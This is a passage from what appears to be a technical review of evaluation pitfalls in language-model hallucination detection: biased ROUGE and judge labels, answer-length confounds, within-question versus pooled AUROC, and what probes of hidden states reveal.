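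## Correctness labels that share the detector's bias: ROUGE and answer length

People marked every answer in RAGTruth, but most studies label thousands of new answers automatically by comparing each one with a short reference answer from the dataset. If the labelling method makes more mistakes on long answers, a detector that responds to length can score well without detecting errors.

Free-form answers get their labels in four main ways:

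- **Exact match** accepts an answer only if it is identical to a reference answer.
- **Word overlap** measures how many words the answer shares with the reference. The usual measure is ROUGE, which was developed for summaries. Answers below a cut-off, often 0.3, count as wrong.
- **A judge**, which is another language model, reads the question, the reference and the answer, and decides whether the answer is right.
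- **Human marking** is the standard for checking the other three, but it is slow and expensive.

Researchers choose the cut-off for word overlap largely by habit. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński et al., 2025) lists published evaluations that used 0.3, 0.5 or a range from 0.1 to 1.0. In late 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (Zhang, Gotti et al., 2025) still used overlap labels, marking answers by exact match and by ROUGE with a cut-off of 0.3.

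### Why word overlap penalises long answers

The common version, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. If that series has m words, the answer has n and the reference has r, the score is

F1 = 2m / (n + r)

The answer's length is in the denominator of the ROUGE score, so every extra word lowers the score. *The Illusion of Progress*, by Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, describes a model that was asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written. The reference is "1813", and the model gave the right year in a 12-word sentence. Its score is 2/13, or 0.15, which is below the 0.3 cut-off, so the answer is labelled "wrong". With a one-word reference, a correct answer passes only if it has five words or fewer.

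Janiak and colleagues found that answers of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below the cut-off, whether or not they were accurate. The formula makes this almost inevitable, because an answer of 75 words (roughly 100 tokens) can pass only if it reproduces at least 14 words of the reference in order, and most references in these datasets are much shorter than that.

ROUGE also makes errors unrelated to length. It scores "23 episodes" at 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes", and "elevation" at 0 against the reference "relief", although both words describe what a topographic map shows. But its most frequent error was penalising long correct answers.

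*Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) defends ROUGE-L as reliable when many answers are correct and fairly short, because it checks whether the key words of the reference appear. That argument is reasonable for answers of one to five words, but for longer ones it fits ROUGE recall (m / r) better than F1, because recall ignores the answer's length.

### What happened when the labels changed

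Janiak and colleagues scored the same detectors with two sets of labels, one from ROUGE-L with a cut-off of 0.3 and one from GPT-4o-mini as a judge. The answers came from Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three question-answering datasets. These are the AUROCs on NQ-Open when the prompt contained no example answers:

| Detector | Mistral, ROUGE labels | Mistral, judge labels | Llama, ROUGE labels | Llama, judge labels |
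|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length alone | 0.934 | 0.634 | 0.834 | 0.616 |
| eRank (spread of hidden states) | 0.925 | 0.678 | 0.825 | 0.632 |
| Eigenscore (variation between samples' hidden states) | 0.873 | 0.669 | 0.816 | 0.686 |
| Perplexity (average uncertainty per token) | 0.852 | 0.584 | 0.709 | 0.700 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | 0.778 | 0.742 |

With ROUGE labels, counting the words in an answer beats every detector in the table. With judge labels, semantic entropy ranks first for both models and length drops to fourth or fifth.

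The paper's headline figure is a relative performance drop of up to 45.9 percent, for perplexity on Mistral's answers. The AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584, a drop of 0.268, or 31 percent of the original score. The paper gets 45.9 percent by dividing the drop by the lower score. It does not calculate relative drops consistently, and reports the same fall for eRank on Llama as 20.2 percent in one table and 16.7 percent in another.

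The headline case may also involve a detector whose scores were reversed. None of the 108 AUROCs in the comparison without example answers is below 0.5, although many are close to it. Detectors with no predictive value should score below 0.5 about half the time, so Janiak and colleagues probably reversed those that ranked answers the wrong way. Mistral's perplexity tends to be lower for longer answers (a correlation of −0.42). Without this reversal, it would rate the long answers that ROUGE marks wrong as likely to be correct, and its AUROC with ROUGE labels would probably be below 0.5.

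Not every detector scored lower when the judge supplied the labels. Semantic entropy's score on TriviaQA with Llama rose from 0.769 to 0.832, and its average over the three datasets barely changed.

The case for trusting the judge more than ROUGE rests on 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers, each marked by three people. The paper reports only summary statistics, but they match the following counts:

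| | Right answers marked wrong | Wrong answers marked right |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 100 of 130 | 3 of 70 |
| Judge | 24 of 130 | 3 of 70 |

Janiak and colleagues deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so these error rates don't apply to ordinary answers. But the full data show a similar problem. Without example answers in the prompt, ROUGE marked 7.8 percent of Mistral's NQ-Open answers correct and the judge marked 39.0 percent correct, so ROUGE marked wrong at least 80 percent of the answers that the judge marked correct. With five short examples in the prompt, the figures were closer, at 20.9 and 35.8 percent.

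### Length rules with better labels

Answer length still helped predict errors when a judge supplied the labels. When the prompt contained examples, the average length of ten sampled answers had a mean AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral, better than Eigenscore (0.694) and perplexity (0.635) but slightly worse than semantic entropy (0.732). For Llama, the best length rule used the variation in length between samples and reached 0.751, while perplexity reached 0.784. Simple length rules were therefore competitive with elaborate detectors, but they didn't beat the best one on average.

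Unlike HaluEval's answers, these were written by the models under study, but some of the success of length rules may come from refusals, which Janiak and colleagues counted as wrong. With examples in the prompt, Llama refused 692 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions, and these refusals make up more than a quarter of its answers labelled wrong. A refusal usually takes a full sentence, while the examples encourage answers of a word or two, so a length rule can easily pick out refusals. Li and colleagues instead left refusals out, and *CHORD* groups them with correct answers. A detector that recognises refusals would gain if they are counted as wrong, gain nothing if they are left out, and lose if they are grouped with correct answers.

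### Independent and shared errors

Labelling errors don't necessarily favour any detector. Santilli and colleagues distinguish errors that are independent of the detector's scores from errors that correlate with them. Let a be the share of answers labelled right that really are right, and b the share of answers labelled wrong that really are wrong. If the labelling errors are independent of the detector's scores among right answers and among wrong ones, their result simplifies to

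measured AUROC = 0.5 + (a + b − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

Suppose half of the answers are wrong and a random 10 percent of the labels are flipped. Then a and b are both 0.9, and a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 scores 0.74. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer et al., 2025) gives a formula with the same result for this balanced case. The loss is larger when fewer answers are wrong. If 10 percent are wrong, the same rate of flipping lowers b to 0.5, because as many right answers as wrong ones are labeled wrong, and the measured AUROC is 0.65.

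Independent errors pull every detector towards 0.5 by the same factor, so with enough data the ranking stays the same. This is no longer true if the label and the detector respond to the same property. Take 50 short and 50 long answers, with half of each group correct. A labelling method gets all the short answers right but marks 60 percent of the correct long ones, 15 of 25, as wrong:

| | Labelled right | Labelled wrong |
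|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 25 | 25 |
| Long answers | 10 | 40 |

A detector that simply rates long answers as more suspect has a true AUROC of 0.5. These labels give 65 × 35 = 2,275 pairs of one "wrong" and one "right" answer. The detector ranks 40 × 25 = 1,000 pairs correctly and 25 × 10 = 250 incorrectly, and ties the other 1,025. Its measured AUROC is therefore (1,000 + 512.5) / 2,275, or 0.66.

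A second detector ignores length and has a true AUROC of 0.70. Every answer labelled right is right, so a = 1, while b = 50/65 = 0.77. This detector therefore scores 0.65 and ranks below the earlier one, which cannot detect errors. The length bias can also lower a detector's score, since one that rates short answers as more suspect would score 0.34.

Many detectors respond to answer length. One standard detector multiplies the probabilities of all tokens in an answer and treats a low product as a sign of error. Even if every token has a probability of 0.9, the product falls from 0.59 for 5 tokens to 0.12 for 20.

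Santilli and colleagues tested eight detectors on four models and four datasets with seven labelling methods. Rules based only on answer length did well when the labels came from word overlap or from embedding similarity, which compares numerical representations of the answer and the reference. The same rules ranked last when the labels came from language-model judges. On 450 human-marked answers, the judges agreed most with people, followed by ROUGE recall. However, ROUGE recall can give a high score to an answer that lists several candidates including the right one.

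The same mechanism may explain part of a result from Zhang and colleagues, who counted how often a model's whole answer occurs word for word in its training data. For questions about a given passage, they found that frequent answers were much more likely to be right under exact match. Long answers rarely occur word for word, and exact match rejects any answer longer than the reference. Repeating the analysis with human labels would show how much of the association, if any, comes from length.

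Researchers can introduce selection bias through their choice of labels, as they can through their choice of layers. Ielanskyi and colleagues chose the labelling method most favourable to each detector. A detector based on the least likely token then ranked in the top three in 50 percent of comparisons, up from 12.5 percent when they averaged over several judges. For answer length, the share rose from 31 to 56 percent.

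### Judges have biases too

A judge can reproduce ROUGE's bias if its instructions are poorly worded. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) compared seven judges with human labels for 900 answers from three small models. One prompt told the judge to treat any claim not supported by the reference as a hallucination. Under this prompt, a right answer counts as wrong if it adds a true detail that the reference lacks, and longer answers have more room for such details. GPT-5.4 rejected 144 of the 147 Mistral answers that the human marker had accepted when given this prompt, and 40 when given one that penalised only contradictions and false details.

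More capable judges can also have this problem. GPT-5.4 was the most affected of the seven, while Claude Opus 4.7's judgments changed little between the two prompts. ROUGE agreed only moderately with the human marker, even with the cut-off tuned to the human labels. The best cut-offs were between 0.03 and 0.07, far below the usual 0.3.

Even with better instructions, the judges' accuracy depended on answer length. The best three disagreed with the human marker on 4 to 5 percent of answers of up to 32 tokens, but on 18 to 19 percent of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. Santilli and colleagues had found no such dependence, but their models answered in a single brief sentence. More errors on long answers don't by themselves favour a length rule. If the judge wrongly rejects as many long answers as it wrongly accepts, the share of long answers marked correct stays the same.

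Style can bias judges as well. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) checked GPT-5-mini against human labels on 1,853 TruthfulQA answers and found 95.3 percent agreement. The judge accepted fewer than 0.5 percent of the wrong answers but rejected 8.5 percent of the right ones, typically because they were hedged or incompletely phrased. A detector that treats hedging as a sign of error would be marked correct when it repeated these mistakes. Probes are especially vulnerable because they can learn the judge's bias from the training labels and then score well on test labels with the same bias.

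### When the judge and the detector share a model

The risk is greatest when the detector is a language model similar to the judge. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) scored detectors on one dataset using both human labels and labels from a language model. They don't name the labelling model, but it is probably their Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge, since both have an accuracy of 74.9 percent.

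| Detector | Likely overlap with the labeller | Accuracy, human labels | Accuracy, model's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge prompt plus three examples | Same model, similar prompt | 0.738 | 0.930 |
| Judge prompt after automatic optimisation | Same model, related prompt | 0.718 | 0.913 |
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares repeated answers | Same model, different method | 0.757 | 0.747 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | Different model | 0.727 | 0.685 |

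Only the detectors that share both a model and a prompt style with the labeller scored higher with the model's labels than with human labels, by almost 0.2. SelfCheckGPT was the most accurate of the four with human labels, but a distant third with the model's labels. Sharing a model was not enough to inflate its score, probably because it relies on agreement between samples rather than a direct verdict.

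Chen and colleagues also flipped 15 percent of the human labels at random. This lowered the accuracy of all four detectors, as expected for independent errors.

### How to validate labels

A study should state what it counts as wrong, including how it treats refusals and true extra details, and compare its labels with a sample marked by people using the same definition. Santilli and colleagues asked people only whether an answer meant the same as the reference, while Valjakka and colleagues also had markers check added details against outside sources. A correct answer with a false date added could therefore be marked right in the first study and wrong in the second.

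A labeling method's overall rate of agreement with humans does not show whether its mistakes depend on answer length. *HALP* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, reports that its judge matched human consensus on 97 percent of 200 examples. That leaves about six disagreements, too few to tell whether they cluster in long answers. In the example with 50 short and 50 long answers, a method with 95 percent agreement would give the length rule an AUROC of 0.55 if all five mistakes were correct long answers marked wrong.

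It is useful to know how often right answers are marked wrong and how often wrong answers are marked right, each broken down by length and style. With about 100 answers that people have marked right in each length band, researchers could estimate an error rate of 20 percent to within 8 points, which is enough to distinguish it from 5 percent. They would need the same number of wrong answers to estimate how often those are marked right. The sample should be random within each band, because picking cases where two labelling methods disagree exaggerates their errors. A second person should mark part of the sample to measure how often people agree. In the study by Valjakka and colleagues, two people disagreed on 29 of 300 answers.

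Researchers should separately report answers that hit a token limit, because cutting an answer off can affect its label, as it did in Kirin's study of a looped model. In Valjakka and colleagues' data, 258 of the 900 answers hit the limit, and the judges agreed less with the human marker on those answers.

Another useful check is to compare answers within length bands, as Rathmayr and colleagues did. In *UMAS* (2026), which scores the uncertainty of systems of several language models, this lowered the average AUROC of length alone from 0.66 to 0.56. The pooled score still matters where length is a real sign of error. For example, on RAGTruth, *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) found hallucinations in 27 percent of the shortest fifth of one Llama model's answers and 85 percent of the longest fifth.

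Comparing detectors under several labelling methods shows whether their ranking depends on the labels. Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend averaging a detector's AUROC over several judges and prompts. Their performance estimates had a standard deviation of up to 0.04 with one judge, and using four judges roughly halved it. Some evidence suggests that good judges lead to similar conclusions. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* reports that its comparison of detectors stayed stable when the judge changed, and Obeso and colleagues found that their probes' AUROCs differed by only about 0.01 between two annotating models.

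But both of those annotators were Claude models, and averaging cannot remove a bias that all the judges share. All seven judges tested by Valjakka and colleagues disagreed with the human marker more often as answers got longer, so a study should also score its detectors on the human-marked sample. The confidence intervals will be wider, but a detector that ranks first only on the judge's labels may be matching the judge's biases.

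## Hard questions or wrong answers: token confidence in mathematics and science

A detector can score well just by recognising hard questions, even if it cannot distinguish a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question. This can happen even when the labels are accurate and the test questions are new.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with an easy question and a hard one, each answered ten times. Nine answers to the easy question are right, and all ten get a confidence of 1. One answer to the hard question is right, and all ten get a confidence of 0. The ten right and ten wrong answers form 100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. A pair counts as one point if the right answer has the higher confidence and half a point if the two are tied.

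| Right answer from | Wrong answer from | Pairs | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | Hard question | 81 | 81 |
| Hard question | Easy question | 1 | 0 |
| Easy question | Easy question | 9 | 4.5 |
| Hard question | Hard question | 9 | 4.5 |

The pooled AUROC is 90/100 = 0.9. The within-question AUROC is 0.5, because every pair from the same question is a tie.

### Splitting the pooled score

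Any pooled AUROC is a weighted average over the two kinds of pair:

pooled AUROC = λ · A_same + (1 − λ) · A_diff

Here λ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both answers are to the same question. A_same is the share of those pairs that the detector ranks correctly, and A_diff is the same share for pairs from different questions. In the example, λ is 0.18, A_same is 0.5 and A_diff is 81/82, or 0.988.

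λ shrinks quickly as the number of questions grows. If every question has the same number of answers, λ is at most 1 divided by the number of questions. With 100 questions, a detector that improved from guessing to perfectly ranking answers to the same question, with A_diff unchanged, would gain at most 0.005 in pooled AUROC. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, points out that many studies store only one answer per question. In those studies, λ is 0 because the pooled score includes no same-question comparisons.

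A detector that recognises errors would also rank answers to different questions correctly, so a high A_diff does not prove that there is a confounder. The pooled score cannot separate the two abilities, and it can put detectors in the wrong order. Suppose one detector ranks 75 percent of both kinds of pair correctly, while another ranks 50 percent correctly within questions and 85 percent across them. With λ at 0.01, the pooled AUROCs are 0.75 and 0.85, so the detector that ranks answers to the same question no better than chance gets the higher score. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) warns of the same reversal when a benchmark combines easier and harder sets of questions. It relates the problem to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data reverses within each group.

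### Five models on competition mathematics and science

Zhou and colleagues measured both abilities on the same answers. They gave five reasoning models the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025, a US mathematics competition for school students, and the 198 graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond. Each model answered each question 512 times, for a total of 660,480 answers.

They computed four confidence measures from the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at each step and averaged each one over the answer. One was the logarithm of the highest probability, and two others summarised how concentrated the probabilities were. The fourth, the logit gap, is the logarithm of the highest probability minus the logarithm of the twentieth-highest, and it is large when the model gives one token a much higher probability than the others.

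The logit gap correctly ranked 0.583 of same-question pairs and 0.801 of different-question pairs, averaged over models and datasets. The pooled AUROC was 0.799, almost the same as the different-question figure, because 99.05 percent of all pairs were different-question pairs.

| Model | Same question | Different questions | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.633 | 0.869 | 0.866 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.642 | 0.848 | 0.846 |
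| Gemma 4-E4B | 0.619 | 0.839 | 0.836 |
| Gemma 4-26B | 0.498 | 0.766 | 0.763 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.526 | 0.686 | 0.684 |

For Gemma 4-26B, token confidence had a pooled score of 0.763 but did no better than chance at separating right from wrong answers to the same question. Results also depended on the confidence measure. The logarithm of the highest probability averaged 0.699 when comparing answers to different questions, but only 0.507 for answers to the same question. Different-question pairs were easier to separate in all 60 combinations of model, dataset and measure, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in 47.

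Part of this advantage comes from questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong, which appear only in different-question pairs. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on questions with mixed outcomes, using another measure of ranking across questions, the chance that the question with the higher average confidence is also the one the model answers correctly more often. For the logit gap, this chance fell from 0.740 on all questions to 0.666 on those with mixed outcomes. The within-question AUROC was 0.615 when every question counted equally, and the interval for the difference between 0.666 and 0.615 ran from −0.007 to 0.112. On questions of intermediate difficulty, the logit gap may therefore be about as good at comparing answers to the same question as at comparing questions, though it is not very good at either.

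Confidence early in an answer reflects the question, and information about the particular answer comes mostly near the end. Over the first 1,000 tokens, the logit gap scored 0.723 at ranking questions, but its within-question AUROC was exactly 0.500, which is chance level. Over the last 1,000 tokens, the within-question AUROC was 0.626.

### How far difficulty alone can go

Bulut tested how high a pooled AUROC can get without any information about the answer being scored. The data were 192,315 answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 mathematics problems. Bulut scored each answer by the share of the model's other answers to the same problem that were right, and got an AUROC of 0.873. The published probes for reasoning models that Bulut cites have AUROCs from 0.79 to 0.95.

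This score ranks wrong answers above right ones to the same problem. If two of four answers are right, each right answer has one right answer among the other three, while each wrong answer has two. The within-question AUROC is therefore 0, but the pooled AUROC is still 0.873. The score can't be used as a detector because it needs the correctness labels, but it shows that a pooled AUROC in this range is not evidence that a score can tell right from wrong answers to the same problem.

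Bulut then reconstructed a published probe that predicts success from the hidden states after four tokens of reasoning. On public data from a 7-billion-parameter model, its pooled AUROC was 0.849, close to the published 0.84. The data had 256 answers to each of 128 problems, so Bulut could also test whether the probe separated right from wrong answers to the same problem. On the 22 problems with enough of both, its within-problem AUROC was 0.496 (95 percent confidence interval 0.466 to 0.527).

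A probe trained on pooled answers may miss a within-question signal because difficulty is much easier to learn. Bulut checked this by subtracting each problem's average hidden state and retraining the probe. The new probe was still at chance after four tokens and reached 0.556 after 32. The hidden states therefore contained some information about the particular attempt, but much less than 0.849 suggests.

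### Code correctness in a new programming language

The same gap appears in code. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, had two models write up to ten programs per problem and ran tests to find out which were correct. They trained detectors on programs in one language (Python, C++ or Java) and tested them on new problems in that language and the other two.

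One comparison varied whether a probe reads the hidden state at the last token of the prompt or the last token of the program. The hidden state can reflect the problem at both points, but it can reflect the code the model wrote only at the second.

| Model and reading point | Pooled, same language | Within problem, same language | Pooled, new language | Within problem, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
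| Qwen3-Coder-30B, before the code | 0.891 | 0.514 | 0.755 | 0.531 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, after the code | 0.895 | 0.620 | 0.795 | 0.627 |
| gpt-oss-20b, before the code | 0.720 | 0.524 | 0.669 | 0.478 |
| gpt-oss-20b, after the code | 0.864 | 0.781 | 0.673 | 0.623 |

For Qwen3-Coder, the pooled AUROC was 0.895 after the model wrote the program, only 0.004 higher than before it had written anything. The within-problem scores before the code should be exactly 0.5, because every program for a problem starts from the same prompt. They aren't, probably because tiny numerical differences between runs break the ties at random.

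The probe on gpt-oss detected more than problem difficulty, with a within-problem AUROC of 0.781, but that score fell to 0.623 in a new language. With Qwen3-Coder, the new language lowered the pooled score by 0.10 but left the within-problem score unchanged, so that probe mainly got worse at ranking problems. The two failures would have looked alike from the pooled scores alone.

In the study's main comparison of several kinds of detector, within-problem AUROCs in a new language ranged from 0.58 to 0.64, and pooled AUROCs from 0.67 to 0.81. For Qwen3-Coder, the best detector within problems was also the simplest. It uses the probability that the model answers "Yes" when asked whether its program is correct. Campos and colleagues conclude that such detectors are better suited to triage across problems than to choosing among programs for the same problem.

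### Which features of a reasoning trace go with right answers

Comparing answers to the same question can also change conclusions about what good reasoning looks like. Models write longer reasoning on harder questions and fail more often on them, so length would correlate with errors even if it had no effect on whether any particular answer was correct.

Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, removed this effect for ten reasoning models. They collected 16 reasoning traces for each of 300 competition mathematics problems and the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions. From each trace's length they subtracted the average length for that question, did the same with correctness, and correlated the differences. They repeated this for two other features:

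- The review ratio is the share of the text that checks or restates earlier steps.
- The failed-step fraction is the share of steps on lines of reasoning that the model abandoned. Claude 3.7 Sonnet identified these by turning each trace into a diagram of its steps.

For most models, the right answers to a question came from shorter traces with less review. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception in mathematics, where more review was associated with right answers. The failed-step fraction was the most consistent feature, with a significant negative correlation with correctness in all ten models on both datasets.

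Feng and colleagues also used the failed-step fraction to choose answers, sampling 64 per question and keeping the one with the lowest fraction. On AIME 2025, this was about 5 to 13 percentage points more accurate than picking an answer at random. Random choice is a weak baseline, however, because one could take a majority vote over the same 64 answers.

Feng and colleagues go further and argue that abandoned steps cause errors. They took traces that had ended in a wrong answer, deleted an abandoned branch and everything after it, and let the model continue from there. Accuracy was about 8 to 14 points higher than when the branch was left in. But deleting the branch also returns the model to an earlier point in an attempt known to have failed, which may raise accuracy regardless of what was deleted. Deleting an equally long stretch of successful steps from the same traces would test this.

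### What a difficulty signal is good for

Many practical decisions are about a question rather than an individual answer. A good estimate of the question's difficulty helps a system decide whether to decline to answer, send the question to a stronger model or spend more computation on it.

Zhou and colleagues used early confidence to decide how many answers to draw. Their method samples answers to a question until 32 of them have a high enough logit gap over the first 1,000 tokens, or until it has drawn 256. Hard questions therefore tend to get more attempts. The method then takes a vote that gives more weight to answers with a high logit gap over the last 500 tokens. Compared with a majority vote over 256 answers, it generated 82.4 percent fewer tokens and raised accuracy from 78.71 to 79.54 percent.

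| Answers drawn | Vote | Accuracy | Tokens, relative to 256 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | Majority | 78.71% | 1.000 |
| 256 | Weighted by late confidence | 79.71% | 1.000 |
| 32 | Majority | 78.27% | 0.125 |
| Set by early confidence | Majority | 78.44% | 0.176 |
| Set by early confidence | Weighted by late confidence | 79.54% | 0.176 |

Most of the reduction in tokens comes from drawing fewer answers, since a plain vote over 32 answers uses even fewer tokens and loses only 0.44 points. Allocating answers by early confidence scores 0.17 points higher than that plain vote but uses about 40 percent more tokens. The gain over the 256-answer vote comes from the late-confidence weights, which rely on the within-question signal. The paper doesn't report the fairest comparison, which would apply the same weights to a fixed 32 answers.

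Token probabilities may not be the best guide to difficulty either. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) defines a problem's difficulty for one model as the share of other models that got it wrong. On two sets of mathematics problems, difficulty had a rank correlation of about 0.25 with average token entropy, 0.49 and 0.57 with answer length, and 0.56 and 0.53 with inconsistency between answers to reworded versions of a problem.

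Most of these correlations persisted on problems that the model under study had solved, at 0.54 for length and 0.49 for inconsistency. An error detector that flagged such a problem would raise a false alarm, even though it would be correct as a measure of difficulty. Difficulty for one model is also not enough to decide which questions to route to a more expensive model. The best candidates are questions that only the weaker model fails, while those that every model fails are poor candidates.

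Researchers may even be able to estimate a problem's difficulty before drawing several answers. *Is Discrete Difficulty Sufficient?* (2026) describes a probe whose predicted entropy rises with the labelled difficulty of mathematics problems and uses it to make repeated sampling more efficient.

A record of past results can help decide when a model should abstain. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Comes from Experience*, find 50 earlier tasks that resemble the new one and on which the model stated a similar confidence, then compute how often it succeeded. They average this rate with the confidence that the model states after reading its record. Dropping the 10 percent of attempts with the lowest confidence raised the success rate on agent tasks, such as operating apps or fixing software, by up to 8.7 points. The models succeeded on at most 80 percent of these tasks, so dropping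 10 percent of attempts could raise the rate by at most 8.9 points. Almost every attempt dropped to achieve the 8.7-point gain was therefore a failure.

### Choosing among answers

Semantic entropy has the same value for every answer to a question, so it cannot help anyone choose among those answers, and its within-question AUROC is 0.5 by construction.

*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether standard measures of confidence predict success at this task. Nine models answered questions from four datasets, and each answer's vote was weighted by the model's confidence in it. The table compares four ways of obtaining that confidence. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The saving is how many fewer answers a weighted vote of ten uses than a plain majority vote with the same accuracy.

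| Source of confidence | Calibration error | Correct ranking within questions | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model states 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Model states 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Probability of the whole response | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| Probability of "1" when asked to rate the answer 0 or 1 | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

The best-calibrated score was the least useful for voting, while the within-question measure correctly ranked all four scores by their usefulness. With only four scores, chance alone would produce that ranking once in 24 tries, but there is a clear reason for it. A score that gives every answer the model's average accuracy on that question is perfectly calibrated, but it gives the answers equal weight, so the weighted vote becomes a majority vote.

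Good within-question ranking doesn't guarantee a more accurate confidence-weighted vote. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, four of five answers give the same wrong result with a confidence of 1 each, and the fifth is right with a confidence of 2. The right answer ranks above all the wrong ones, but the wrong result wins the vote by 4 to 2.

Among answers to the same question, confidence can also be higher for the wrong ones. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues, 2026) tested six scores on 20 combinations of model and benchmark, using only problems that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. For Ministral3-14B, three scores based on token probabilities had average AUROCs between 0.32 and 0.42, so this model tended to be more confident when it was wrong. The score that did best in 15 of the 20 combinations measured whether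 the model reached the same answer when it redid the last quarter of its reasoning. Its AUROCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.80.

Some of that success may reflect how common an answer is, because a common answer is more likely to come up again. A majority vote already uses this information. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a probe had within-question AUROCs of 0.650 and 0.637 on two sets of about 1,000 questions with mixed outcomes. The share of the ten samples that agreed with an answer did about as well, at 0.637 and 0.669. So choosing the answer with the highest probe score was almost no better or worse than a majority vote.

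### Limits of the within-question measure

Within-question AUROC uses only questions that the model answers sometimes correctly and sometimes incorrectly. In Zhou and colleagues' data, 865 of 1,290 combinations of model and question qualified, and in Bulut's probe test only 22 of 128 problems had enough correct and incorrect answers. The measure therefore leaves out mistakes that a model makes every time, such as those caused by a firmly learned misconception. A detector might catch these mistakes by comparing them with answers to other questions, but its within-question AUROC would not reflect that.

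The result also depends on how a study averages over questions. Zhou and colleagues' logit gap scores 0.583 when every pair counts equally and 0.615 when every question counts equally. Weighting pairs equally gives more influence to questions with a balanced mix of right and wrong answers. When a study has few questions, a handful of them can dominate either average. Bulut found that most of the signal in the first few tokens came from three of the 22 problems.

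In two of those three problems, the wrong answers were four to six times shorter than the right ones. Comparing answers to the same question removes its difficulty as a confounder, but the answers still differ in length, format and wording. Zhou and colleagues also found that models are more confident about digits and punctuation than about ordinary words, so an answer with more calculation can have higher average confidence whether or not it is right. Surface baselines such as length therefore need to be scored within each question too.

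Sampling settings can also be confounders. Feng and colleagues drew their traces at four temperatures, except for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which allowed only one. Temperature controls how random a model's choices are, and a higher temperature could make a trace both more rambling and more often wrong. Rambling and error would then be correlated even among answers to the same question. Comparing only traces drawn at the same temperature would rule this out.

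Researchers who have only one answer per question cannot compute the measure. They can sample more answers or, if that isn't possible, test whether their detector beats a baseline that uses only the question.

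## What hidden states add to the question and the visible answer

A question-only baseline also tests the popular claim that language models "know" internally when they are wrong. The evidence for this claim is that probes predict errors well. But a model computes its hidden states from the question and the answer it has written so far, so a probe can succeed by picking up properties visible in the text. If a model had private knowledge of its errors, its hidden states would contain information about them that is missing from the question, the visible answer, the output probabilities and other models' hidden states.

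### Predicting success before the answer

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, read the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. They used six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and marked one answer per question. Their probe averages the hidden states for questions the model went on to get right (μ₁) and for those it got wrong (μ₀), then scores a new hidden state h by its position along the line between the two averages:

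score(h) = (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖, with w = μ₁ − μ₀ and μ halfway between them

They chose the layer on 10,000 TriviaQA questions, used cross-validation to train and test the probe on the remaining 50,000 or so, and then tested it without retraining on five other datasets. These covered people's birth years, which countries cities are in, Olympic gold medallists, simple sums, and the school mathematics problems of GSM8K.

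Neither of their two black-box baselines uses hidden states. In one, the model states its confidence from 0 to 100. The other is a question-only baseline, a logistic regression that reads an embedding of the question (3,072 numbers from a separate OpenAI model that represent its meaning). It learned from the same correctness labels as the probe. These are the AUROCs, averaged over the six models:

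| Tested on | Probe | Question-only baseline | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, as in training | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Simple sums | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Olympic medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

On TriviaQA, the question-only baseline beat the probe for five of the six models, all but Llama-3.3-70B. The probe had an advantage only on new datasets, where it beat both baselines in 22 of 24 comparisons, excluding GSM8K, on which no probe scored above 0.601. For birth years, the paper's text gives margins of 10 to 22 points, but its table implies 6 to 12.

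Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the hidden states contain information about the model's own abilities that is not in the question, but the transfer results support a weaker claim. A baseline trained on trivia learns which trivia topics the model tends to get wrong, which helps little with thousands of city questions that all have the same wording. The probe may respond to how well known a city or person is, or to how large the numbers in a sum are, and these properties make questions easier or harder for every model. In the birth-year data, Mistral-7B's highest-scoring correct answers were for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein.

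Refusals such as "I don't know" counted as wrong and tended to have the lowest scores, so the probe partly predicts whether the model will answer.

### Clues in the question

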